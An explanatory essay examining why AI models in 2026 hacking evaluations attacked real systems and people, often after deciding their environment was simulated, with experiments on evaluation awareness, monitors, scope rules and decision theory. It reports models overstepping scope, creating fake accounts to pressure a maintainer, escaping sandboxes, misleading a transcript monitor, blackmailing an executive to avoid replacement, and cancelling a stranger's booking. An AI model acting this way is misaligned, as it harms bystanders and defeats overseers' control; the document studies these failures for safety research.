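The internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet was real before it wrongly decided that it was in a replica. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged that 66% of it pointed to the real internet. In its original reasoning, the model had judged that 31% pointed to the real internet and 38% to a simulation, and had called most of the rest ambiguous. In 75% of replays of this stage, the model decided that the internet was simulated.

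The model admitted its bias much more readily than Mythos 5 did. When a researcher asked about it, the model conceded at least some bias in every answer and conceded it fully in 60% of them. In 28%, it also changed its conclusion to say that the environment was real. But the question was leading, which makes the admissions less informative. The researcher had first described how the model dismissed evidence that the environment was real, then asked whether that was biased.

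More worryingly, when the researchers asked whether the model would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those, it continued with its task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do. A rule against attacking real systems gives little protection if the model also decides which systems are real and can finish its task only by deciding that its target is not.

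In the original run, the model eventually recognised a company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it. In July, this had seemed to be a reliable response to evidence. The September replays began at the same point and continued for up to ten actions. In some, the researchers added text to the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there.

| Change made before the replay | Replays in which the model stopped |
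|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company name or other details made to look fictional | 0% |
| Neutral text added to the reasoning | 14% |
| Statement in the reasoning that the situation was real | 100% |
| Statement in the reasoning that the internet was simulated | 0% |

Because the baseline was so low, the two falls to 0% are weaker evidence than the rise to 100%. The neutral text result suggests that adding any text may have some effect, though a much smaller one than stating that the situation was real. Changing the stated belief changed this model's behaviour, unlike that of Mythos 5 in the earlier test. However, the tests are not equivalent, because the researchers gave Mythos 5 evidence to interpret, while here they wrote the conclusion into the model's own reasoning.

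The 5.5% rate alone doesn't show how long the model would have continued the attack. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, about half of such runs would stop within 120 further actions. If the model tended to repeat its earlier decision, most runs could continue much longer. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

In another set of replays, the model saw only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. It never attacked the real targets, but it always began looking for other targets that might be simulated. Mythos 5 did the same in 22% of its replays. A model that keeps looking for simulated targets on the real internet is likely to eventually mistake a real one for a simulated one.

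### Mistakes about permission

A belief in simulation can't explain what Opus 4.7 did. When researchers paused its transcript and asked whether the target was a real operating company, it answered yes 89% of the time. On average, it put the probability at 47% that the organisers had arranged for a real company to take part, 27% that the system had been built for the exercise, and 25% that it belonged to an unrelated company. In replays of key moments, it questioned in its reasoning who owned the system or who had authorised the attack only 1.5% of the time. As described earlier, signs that access was forbidden restrained it much more than further evidence that the company was real.

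The early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar mistake. In 79% of its answers, it said the exercise's designers had built the systems it was attacking, and in the rest it said real outsiders were taking part by arrangement. Only about 1% of its reasoning passages raised the possibility that the systems were unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic is less concerned about this case because the model tried to abandon the task seven more times after its first attempt to do so failed.

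### Error, rationalisation, momentum or indifference

Mythos 5 plausibly acted partly on a sincere but mistaken belief that its environment was simulated. Its prompt described a simulation, realistic details are normal in such exercises, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. A plain statement that the host was real also prevented the original attack. But a sincere belief would still have been unreasonable, because the model never systematically tested its surroundings, even while it was searching for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, an unlikely part of an exercise.

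Rationalisation means constructing a justification for something one is already inclined to do. It fits how Mythos 5 reinterpreted almost every sign of reality and withdrew its doubts when researchers asked why it was continuing. Anthropic also looked for evidence of rationalisation in the model's internal activity. One tool, the T-lens, measures how closely this activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. When Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, words of doubt such as "perhaps" were slightly more prominent in this activity than in a comparison sample (11.6% of token positions compared with 8.2%), although the text itself expressed no doubt.

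Another tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns a model's internal activity into a written description. Of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, 44 had descriptions indicating that the environment was real. Descriptions indicated rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. For the internal research model, they indicated rationalisation in 10 of the 210 answers where the model said it would stop if the target were real but then continued.

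These results are suggestive at best. The autoencoder can invent descriptions, and Anthropic notes that a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" may only restate what the model was openly writing. The result for the internal research model is somewhat better controlled, because the researchers found no reliable signal in answers where that model acknowledged a real target and stopped. But 10 cases out of 210 are too few to show that hidden knowledge explains most of the behaviour.

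Momentum has stronger experimental support than hidden knowledge, because moving the same reminder by a few turns changed what the model did. Momentum may also help explain the rationalisation. Once the plan was under way, the model was less likely to reconsider it and more likely to interpret new facts as allowing the next step. The increase in doubt after the second compaction would fit this account if the summary interrupted the plan, but nobody tested that directly.

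Mythos 5 was sometimes indifferent to whether the internet was real. In five passages, it responded to signs of reality by noting that its next step would work either way. But none of these passages concerned a harmful action, and its response to the blunt statement shows that it was not completely indifferent. It behaved more as if it had to be nearly certain that the internet was real before it would stop. In the earlier decision example, a 1% chance that the target was real was enough to justify stopping, but Mythos 5 often continued after writing that the target might well be real.

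The most likely explanation is that the model started with a false belief, became more committed to its plan, and needed very strong evidence to stop. The replays can't show how much each factor contributed. They started from transcripts that already contained the model's earlier choices, and in the longer ones another Claude model invented the tool outputs. Language models also graded most of the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between versions more than individual percentages, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect all versions about equally.

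### A habit from simulated training

Anthropic also searched its training environments for cases in which models justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying that a website or application was simulated. It found this in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes. In one case, the model used a colleague's credit card without clear permission, saying that it was in a sandbox.

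The model was right that these websites were not real. Many of the tasks were faulty and could not be solved as intended, so it tried actions such as inventing data and guessing passwords. Within the affected kinds of task, this behaviour fell from about 0.65% of episodes early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training, which is evidence against the idea that training consistently rewarded it. The late figure for Claude Opus 5 was higher, at 0.21%, but Opus 5 showed less biased reasoning in later tests. How often the behaviour occurred in training therefore doesn't explain why Mythos 5 was worse.

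A training decision may explain more. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early versions of impossible tasks, rewarding the model on them only for accepting failure. It trained another without them and changed the rewards to discourage unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it.

Anthropic later trained a copy from midway through Mythos 5's training with a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, with higher scores for more biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. The comparison supports training models to give up on impossible tasks, but the tests were simulated, so they can't show how often the released model would have attacked a real system.

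### The monitor that believed the model

Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor that reviews transcripts afterward. Checking actions before they run worked better in two of the three cases Anthropic tested. The monitor built into Claude Code's automatic mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's during their incidents. In a small number of replays, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action after a block, and the monitor blocked it again, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company.

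The same monitor would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions. Anthropic suggests that the run looked too much like an ordinary exercise, and the monitor had instructions not to block an exercise's intended activities.

### The UK AI Security Institute incident

AISI had deliberately connected its July test to the internet, so an accidental connection can't explain what happened. AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

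A belief in simulation did play a part, but the agent applied it more to the people than to GitHub. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent decided that GitHub was probably "genuinely real". The agent still appears to have treated the real developers as part of the test scenario.

AISI later ran simulated replications of the test. In some, the researchers edited a summary of the model's progress to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the evaluation. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the rate of attacks did not fall. The model's incorrect justifications also always favoured the conclusion that the targets were simulated, whereas random mistakes should sometimes have favoured the conclusion that they were real.

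*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* also reports that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Compared with the stated probabilities in Anthropic's replays, this is stronger evidence against the explanation that the model simply mistook real systems for simulated ones, although the people in these replications were in fact simulated.

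AISI's result seems to conflict with the replays in which a plain statement always stopped Mythos 5's original upload. The position of the statement may explain the difference. Anthropic put it in the latest tool output, while AISI put it in a summary of earlier work. The scope reminders also lost much of their effect within a few turns, which fits this explanation. But the tasks differed too, so confirming it would require an experiment that moved the same statement within the same transcript.

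The problem occurs in more than one model, but its frequency varies greatly. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the AISI transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI found similar failures in models from other developers.

AISI's design also contributed. Cyber Daily reports that a configuration error left the tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The testers had also assumed they didn't need to forbid social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access. The Record quotes AISI's warning that its design choices enabled the incident "to some degree". An impossible task doesn't excuse an attack on a bystander, but it makes the result a poor estimate of how often the model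 would attack someone during ordinary work.

### The Meta and Google cases

Meta's case had a similar immediate cause to Anthropic's. According to Scientific American, a testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model then exploited a vulnerability at another company. This does not show that the model thought the company was simulated. It could have mistaken the company for a real target it was allowed to attack, as Opus 4.7 did, or not considered whether the company was real.

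The evidence about Google is thinner. The Indian Express lists Google among companies that have disclosed undesired behaviour by AI agents, but this does not establish that a model mistook a real system for a simulated one. Without an account of the model's reasoning, the Google case should not count as further evidence of that error.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. In his view, the incidents shared a lack of monitoring.

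### METR's independent investigation

Most of the detailed evidence about the four Claude incidents comes from Anthropic, which built the models and has an interest in how people interpret the results. In September, Anthropic announced that METR would independently investigate all four. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It initially lasts eight weeks and may be extended.

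Two other METR projects examine Anthropic, but neither provides independent findings about why the four models attacked real targets. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of Anthropic's August risk report using only the internal version of that report, without the wider access that Anthropic has promised to independent evaluators. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes METR's analysis of how quickly Anthropic is developing its systems.

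Outsiders can already check some of Anthropic's claims about Mythos 5, because the company published the transcript of that incident. METR's access matters more for the other three incidents. METR could compare the incident runs with similar runs in which the models behaved well, to test whether biased reasoning was unusual, or common but visible only when the network happened to be open.

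## Whether a system should act differently when it thinks nothing is real

Developers use practice copies to find out what the cloud agent would do with the live account. If the agent behaves differently whenever it notices a copy, they can't learn this from the test. The agent will also sometimes mistake the live account for a copy, and deleting the bookings database there could harm people. These are reasons for the agent to hold back even when it correctly recognises a copy, where deleting the database harms nobody.

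Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes an unauthorised deletion in 10% of runs when it believes the account is a copy and in 1% when it believes the account is live. If it recognises the copy in 80% of test runs, its deletion rate in testing is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%. If it mistakes the live account for a copy in 5% of real runs, its deletion rate in real use is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.45%. The test therefore overstates the real rate by a factor of nearly six. About a third of the real deletions happen in the 5% of runs where the agent mistakes the live account for a copy.

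### Suspecting a simulation and suspecting a test

AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* distinguishes simulation awareness from evaluation awareness, which is a model's suspicion that someone is testing its conduct. A test may overestimate misconduct if the model behaves worse because it thinks its targets are fake, and underestimate it if the model behaves better because it thinks someone is grading its conduct.

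A model that suspects it is being tested can still misjudge what the testers want. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control robots, one model wrote that its environment was a simulated evaluation and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse. It then decided that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done", and poured.

The best-known figures on evaluation awareness come from a much older model, Claude Opus 4. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave it access to a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. They also told it to consider whether the situation was a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated it was a test.

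Because the model's own reasoning determined which group each run fell into, these figures don't show that believing in a test made the model behave better. Reading the emails carefully might have led the model both to notice that they were contrived and to find a better answer than blackmail. A model already inclined to blackmail might also have had less reason to question the scenario. Either would produce a gap even if the belief had no effect.

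*SayDo* has the same limitation. For each of three open-weight models, episodes with signs of evaluation awareness were less often unsafe than episodes without them. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of episodes with these signs were unsafe, compared with 39% of those without. To learn how suspicion affects behavior, researchers have to vary it while keeping the rest of the situation the same.

### Changing the suspicion directly

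The simplest way to influence whether a model treats a prompt as a test is to tell it whether it is in one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that produces a particular marker more often when it treats a prompt as an evaluation. Telling the model in its instructions that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more common, while telling it that the scenario was not an evaluation pushed the rate close to zero on every dataset. Calling the scenario a deployment had a much weaker effect, possibly because a developer can evaluate a model that is already in use.

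This comparison is causal because the researchers chose the wording. But they studied a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately give a trait in order to study it. The result shows that a sentence in the prompt can strongly affect such a trait, but it doesn't show how many ordinary models have the trait.

Activation steering changes the model's internal activity instead of its instructions. At a chosen layer of the network, researchers add a direction v, which they associate with some concept, to the model's activity h:

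h′ = h + λv

λ sets the strength and can be negative to suppress the concept. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), steering towards "evaluation" made models say more often that they were being tested. The effect varied between models, and in Qwen3-8B only a narrow band of layers produced most of it. Very strong steering made the models produce empty or broken text. The experiment shows that the internal direction affects what models write about tests, which is not yet evidence that it affects how they treat other people's databases.

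*Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated modestly increased some misaligned behaviour. The model cooperated more with harmful instructions and misuse, but results on other tests changed little. Anthropic gives two possible interpretations. The model may be more willing to assist misuse in real use than its tests suggest. Or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real requests and the tests would be accurate.

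thezvi thinks it should not be hard to find out which is right. One way would be to suppress the same representations while the model answers harmful requests that real users once sent. If the model refuses less often there too, the suspicion is helping it to recognise misuse. If its refusals don't change, the suspicion probably made it behave better only in tests.

Steering experiments have a further weakness, because a direction labelled "evaluation" may also represent other traits. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three open-weight models and found that steering one commonly changed many others. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering GPT-OSS-20b towards sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming. So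 if a model behaves worse when "evaluation" is suppressed, this could be partly because it has also become less eager to please. The 2026 experiments suggest that evaluation awareness has a modest effect on conduct, far smaller than a causal reading of the blackmail figures would imply, though they used different models and tasks.

### GPT-6 Astra and the missing line

In September 2026, AISI published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through something the victim relies on, such as a public software package. The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios based on real intrusions from that summer. In each, the tested model faced a difficult hacking exercise and appeared to have internet access by accident. Most runs began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, invented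 the results of every command, so nothing the tested model did could reach a real system. AISI ran each scenario five times, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

GPT-6 Astra attempted to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. These rates could have been higher with more time, because some runs ended while the model was still struggling to create a fake account. GPT-5.5's 0% rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because AISI later found that the model mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for not attacking, whereas Astra, when it held back, mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

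The instructions listed certain internal networks as in scope. In one published example, they also ruled out the model's own network and the server that scored the exercise, but didn't mention the public internet. Astra sometimes justified an attack on the grounds that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. AISI then added one line: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing, the most severe behaviour fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

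The added line was about permission and contained no information about whether the targets were real, so it should have made little difference if Astra had attacked only because it thought they were fake. Much of the behaviour therefore depended on how clearly the instructions stated the scope. Simulation awareness may still have contributed, since a model may use "this is fake" as an excuse only when its instructions leave room for one.

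On the same ten scenarios, Astra also asked the operator to approve a specific action in 82% of runs. The reply was always an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this message as permission in 44% of runs, in some cases after writing that it was automatic. The two older models never asked. Asking is better, but only if the surrounding program can return a real answer or report that nobody is available.

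### How far simulation awareness excuses Astra

The obvious defence of Astra is that its targets really were simulated. It found a real bug in a simulated CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. In the later investigation, it said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. AISI accepts that simulation awareness may have caused some of the attacks and that it can't say how many.

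Its researchers still find the behaviour worrying, partly because of what Astra believed. Within a single run, the model often called the same target real at one point and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked targets it had described as probably real. It also gave false evidence of a simulation. For example, it claimed that a file's fingerprint was synthetic because it had 63 characters instead of 64, but the fingerprint had 64. This suggests that Astra was making an excuse, but it may only have miscounted through carelessness.

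Their other argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on what Astra believed. The exercise had a scope and the model went outside it, which is a failure to follow instructions whether or not the environment is simulated. AISI's later report goes further and recommends that evaluators count misconduct as important evidence even when the model says its environment is simulated, since some models also say this in real use. That seems right as a reason to investigate, but the 29% figure still isn't an estimate of how often Astra would attack a real project.

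### Newer Claude models in replications

Anthropic built its own replication, in which the only solution to a hacking exercise lies outside the stated scope. It counted how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into an outside system. AISI separately ran eight models through its 100 scenarios. Four Claude models appear in both sets of results.

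| Model | AISI: attempted to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: took a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Both tests rank Mythos 5 as by far the worst, but their results for the two newest models are very different. One reason is that Anthropic counted faking an identity as severe, while AISI's column covers only a later stage of the attack. Anthropic also warns that the model running its scenarios tries to draw out misconduct. A figure such as "about 30%" is useful for comparing models within one test, but the same model may get a different figure on another test.

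In Anthropic's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was a simulation. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people it met as bots or actors. No model did severe harm while writing that both the infrastructure and the people were real.

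This could mean that the newer models follow a rule against harming real targets and correctly recognised fake ones, or that, when faced with an impossible task, they looked for a reason to think the targets were fake. Anthropic can't separate these explanations, because the targets were fake either way. Some of the simulated people's messages sounded like the language model that wrote them, and a model that notices this has good evidence that it is in a simulation. Testers could learn more by fixing such flaws one at a time. If a model still concludes that it is in a simulation after the evidence is gone, something other than evidence is producing the conclusion.

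Evaluation awareness may distort the results in the other direction. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, but it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when the researchers asked afterwards. The newer Claude models were much more aware that they were being tested. Their lower attack rates may reflect better conduct or a better ability to recognise tests, and AISI doesn't claim to know which. Because AISI's rate for Astra may be too high and its rates for the newest Claude models too low, the gap between the two companies' models deserves little weight.

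The problem also occurs outside hacking exercises. In Anthropic's tests on ordinary software and data tasks, Mythos 5 tried to escape its sandbox in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), agents assigning staff to projects in a simulated office often wrote that they might be under evaluation.

### The cues that give a simulation away

If awareness distorts tests, testers can try to make their simulations more convincing. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, gives an unusually full list of what went wrong in one attempt. His agents ran the life-support systems of a simulated lunar habitat with a crew of four. In early versions, they noticed that:

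- equipment readings were zero at the start, because the plant had never run;
- sensor timestamps counted up from zero instead of showing a date;
- the crew had placeholder names;
- two readings taken one after the other had the same time;
- sensor names and reporting conventions matched BioSim, a publicly available simulator.

One agent also read files outside its workspace, found the planned attack labelled as test material and refused to go along with it. Habdank corrected each fault. For instance, he ran the plant for 24 simulated hours before the agent took over, and he gave the crew the names of living astronauts.

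Language models are bad at inventing file fingerprints, so AISI gave the model that ran its simulation a program for calculating them. AISI also let this model go back and replace a reply when the tested model spotted a mistake.

After Habdank's repairs, his agents no longer described the habitat as a simulation in their written reports, but some still mentioned a simulation in their reasoning. Grok 4.7 did so in 54 of 72 episodes before any attack began, compared with 6 of 84 for Grok 4.6 with the same instructions. A tester who read only the reports would have thought the repairs had worked. Habdank had no reasoning to read for several other models, including GPT-5.6, so we can't tell from their reports whether they recognised the simulation.

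Recognising the simulation didn't make Grok 4.7 safer. Habdank added messages to the habitat's telemetry arguing that keeping the crew alive was not the agent's task. When the agent's instructions attributed these messages to a trusted source, Grok 4.7 switched off life support in all six episodes, five of them after referring to a simulation. When the instructions attributed the same text to a peer, it again referred to a simulation in five of six episodes but never switched anything off. With only six episodes in each group, the rates are uncertain, but the source's apparent authority clearly mattered more than whether the agent had called the habitat a simulation.

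### Three policies

Developers could train a system to act freely when it judges that its surroundings are simulated. This would save effort, since nobody benefits when an agent protects a practice database as if it were valuable. But the policy gives an agent with an impossible task a reason to decide that its targets are fake, and the real intrusions of 2026 show that a model can keep deciding this for a long time. The policy also makes tests least informative about the agents that are best at recognising them.

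A more cautious policy is to treat every situation as real unless someone with the authority to know has said otherwise. Anthropic takes roughly this position in its January 2026 constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal, and to consider what would be at stake if it were real. This policy removes most of the reward for finding flaws in a simulation, and it is consistent with the expected-harm rule for uncertain targets.

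Getting a model to follow this policy is much harder than stating it. Astra often wrote that it should treat its environment as real, but then sometimes attacked anyway. Anthropic published its constitution months before it released Mythos 5. The policy also doesn't cover an agent that accepts that a target is real but believes it is allowed to attack, as Opus 4.7 did.

The remaining policy is for the system to stay within its agreed scope whether or not it thinks the situation is real. OpenAI's Model Spec, its counterpart to the constitution, leans toward this policy in its rules for agents, under which a model should stay within a scope of autonomy agreed with the people it works for. Suppose the cloud agent is told to practise a recovery on the account named "staging" and finds that it can also reach the bookings database. If it may act freely in simulations, it has to work out whether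 the database is a copy. Under the scope rule, it leaves the database alone in either case, because nobody included it in the scope. Tests also become more informative, because going outside the scope is a violation in a simulation too.

The scope rule has the best experimental support of the three. Astra responded to the added line, and signs of missing permission restrained Opus 4.7. But the rule isn't sufficient. Four of the 49 runs still ended in the most severe behaviour. When AISI replayed its own incident, it added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary of Mythos 5's earlier work and made 16 edits indicating that the target was a real outsider. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

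Many everyday tasks also have no written scope. Taraz and colleagues describe a case from August 2026 in which a user asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled another member's reservation and could not undo the cancellation. A list of networks would not have covered this case. The agent needed to recognise that a stranger's booking was real and that its user had no right to cancel it.

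The two stricter policies therefore work better together. The scope determines what an agent may act on, and if the scope doesn't cover a case or is ambiguous, the agent should assume the consequences are real. The gate still has to check the target, in case the employee names the live database by mistake.

### The objection from security exercises

People who run security exercises need models to carry out attacks, and a model that refused because a practice server might be real would get a score that didn't measure its ability. On this view, a model has to act differently in simulations for them to serve their purpose.

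The objection rules out a policy of refusing every attack, but it doesn't establish that a model should act on its own judgement that a target is fake. In an exercise, the model may attack because it has permission, just as it may attack a live website whose owner has hired testers. In the AISI scenarios, for example, the model had full permission to attack the listed networks, and the researchers counted only what it did outside them.

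Scope rules make more work for the organisers. If the intended solution passes through a package registry, they have to include the practice registry in the scope, which may give away part of the puzzle. They can reduce this problem by authorising a whole range of addresses, including machines that play no part in the solution. Exercises that measure whether a model can find unexpected routes need an even wider range. But if the model can widen the scope itself, the exercise is unsafe whenever the network is open by mistake.

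### Doubt as a restraint

Some AI researchers have proposed keeping a powerful system in check by making it unsure whether its surroundings are real. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a plan in which developers would train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one and repeat this several times. By the time the AI reached the real world, it would have learned that an apparent escape may only lead to another test. If it then saw a chance to seize control, it might hold back for fear that its real creators were watching.

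The proposal relies on a simple calculation. Let q be the probability that the system assigns to being in a simulation whose operators would punish it, L what it would lose if they did, and G what it would gain by seizing control of the real world. A purely self-interested system holds back if

qL > (1 − q)G

If the loss and the gain are equal, any q above 50% is enough. If the gain is a hundred times the loss, q has to exceed 99%. The doubt therefore has to be strongest when the gain is largest, which is the case the proposal is meant for.

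If Anyone Builds It argues that a superintelligent system would be far less uncertain than that. In one example, the system uses its full abilities to make a stock market trade, then watches a billion human trades respond over the next day. The operators could invent a billion stupid trades, but they couldn't invent a whole civilisation's response to a trade cleverer than any they could make themselves.

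The system might still wonder whether more advanced beings are simulating the whole universe. *If Anyone Builds It* replies that the system would have no particular reason to think such beings cared how it treated humans. They might as easily reward it for treating them badly, so these remote possibilities give it no clear direction. This reply is convincing against a vague fear of simulators. The claim that a system would see through every human-made simulation is harder to assess, because it concerns abilities that no existing system has. Current models make mistakes about what is real, such as taking the real internet for a replica and correct file fingerprints for fakes.

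For current models, a more immediate problem is that doubting whether a situation is real can remove a restraint. The calculation above describes a system that cares about its own fate. But a system that holds back to avoid hurting people expects to do less harm if the people are less likely to be real, so training it to doubt reality would weaken its reason to be careful. In Anthropic's replication, every severely harmful run included a statement that the environment or the people in it were not real.

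A weaker form of the idea is more defensible. If developers make some tests hard to distinguish from ordinary work, a model that can't tell them apart has a reason to behave equally well in both. The model only has to suspect that someone may be checking its conduct, and can still believe that its actions have consequences. To keep that suspicion from becoming a doubt about whether anything is real, testers would have to build checks into real tasks with minor consequences rather than into elaborate simulations.

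## Counterfactual choices in decision theory, and when they should bind

Some problems in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, complicate the rule that nothing inside a simulation counts as done. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent's reasoning about an option it won't take leads it to make a bad real choice. In Newcomb's problem and similar problems, someone simulates the agent's choice in advance and acts on the result, so the simulated choice has real consequences. Much of this work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and from philosophers who disagree with it.

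### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. It knows its own program and reasons by formal proof. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of this form, where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10:

"If the agent takes the $5, it gets x, and if it takes the $10, it gets y."

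If the agent finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The agent also knows the program that makes up the rest of the world, which is short and pays out whichever amount the agent takes.

It looks as if no such proof could exist, so the agent should end up with $10. But if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955. Suppose a proof system can show, for some statement P, that a proof of P would make P true. The theorem says that the system can then prove P itself. With □ meaning "it is provable that", this is

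□(□P → P) → □P

Let P be the statement that the agent gets $5 if it takes the $5 and nothing if it takes the $10. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent will eventually find the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it will take the $5.
3. The world will pay $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent will not take the $10. In formal logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
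5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can establish this, because it has the code of both programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Step 1 only supposes that a proof exists, but the agent's program acts on proofs, so the supposition fixes what the agent does. That action then makes the supposed statement true. The $10 bill looks worthless only because the agent doesn't take it.

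Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although it contains no logical error. P is true in the logician's sense of "if", but the agent wrongly uses it to predict what would happen if it took the $10. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* traces the fault to a rule hidden in the program that makes the agent take the $5 if it can prove that it will, even though such a proof is no reason to take it.

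More experience doesn't help, since the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what would happen if it did. An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem. It normally values an action using the probability of each outcome given that action, but if it is certain that it won't take the action, calculating those probabilities means dividing zero by zero.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument does not distinguish what is provable in principle from what a particular search finds. This is a fair objection to careless versions, but limiting the search does not solve the problem. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and speed.

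The program also looks rigged, because it takes the $10 only by default. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider an agent that searches short proofs first and takes whichever bill the first proof it finds favours. In this simple world, the honest proof is short and the agent gets the $10. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* points out that a long calculation placed before the larger payout would lengthen the honest proof. The spurious proof would stay about the same length, because it doesn't involve that part of the program.

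Although nobody expects a future machine to lose $5 this way, Demski and Garrabrant use the problem to show that researchers lack a good account of how people reason so easily about choices they won't make. A woman who knows she will take the $10 may think she would take the $5 only if she were blind. Her absurd prediction is harmless because it concerns the worse option, but the formal agent makes its absurd prediction about the better option and so takes the $5.

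### Repairs and what they cost

One repair is to have the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. To see why this blocks the spurious proof, suppose the agent had proved that taking the $10 bill pays nothing. The world's program pays $10 to anyone who takes that bill, so the agent could also prove that it won't take the bill. The rule would then make the agent take it, so the proof system would have proved something false. A sound proof system can't do that, so the spurious proof can't exist.

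An agent with a sound proof system never has to carry out this threat. But it must look for proofs about its own actions before it compares payoffs, and search far enough to catch any spurious proof it might find later. The rule only stops the agent from proving that it won't take an option, so the agent's estimate of that option's value may still not be sensible.

Adding a little uncertainty has the same weakness. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always takes the left-hand path. It knows that it might go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but then it would be insane and much else would go wrong, so it concludes that going right is terrible. The probabilities are all well defined, but they describe what happens when damaged circuits make the agent go right, not what would happen if it chose to.

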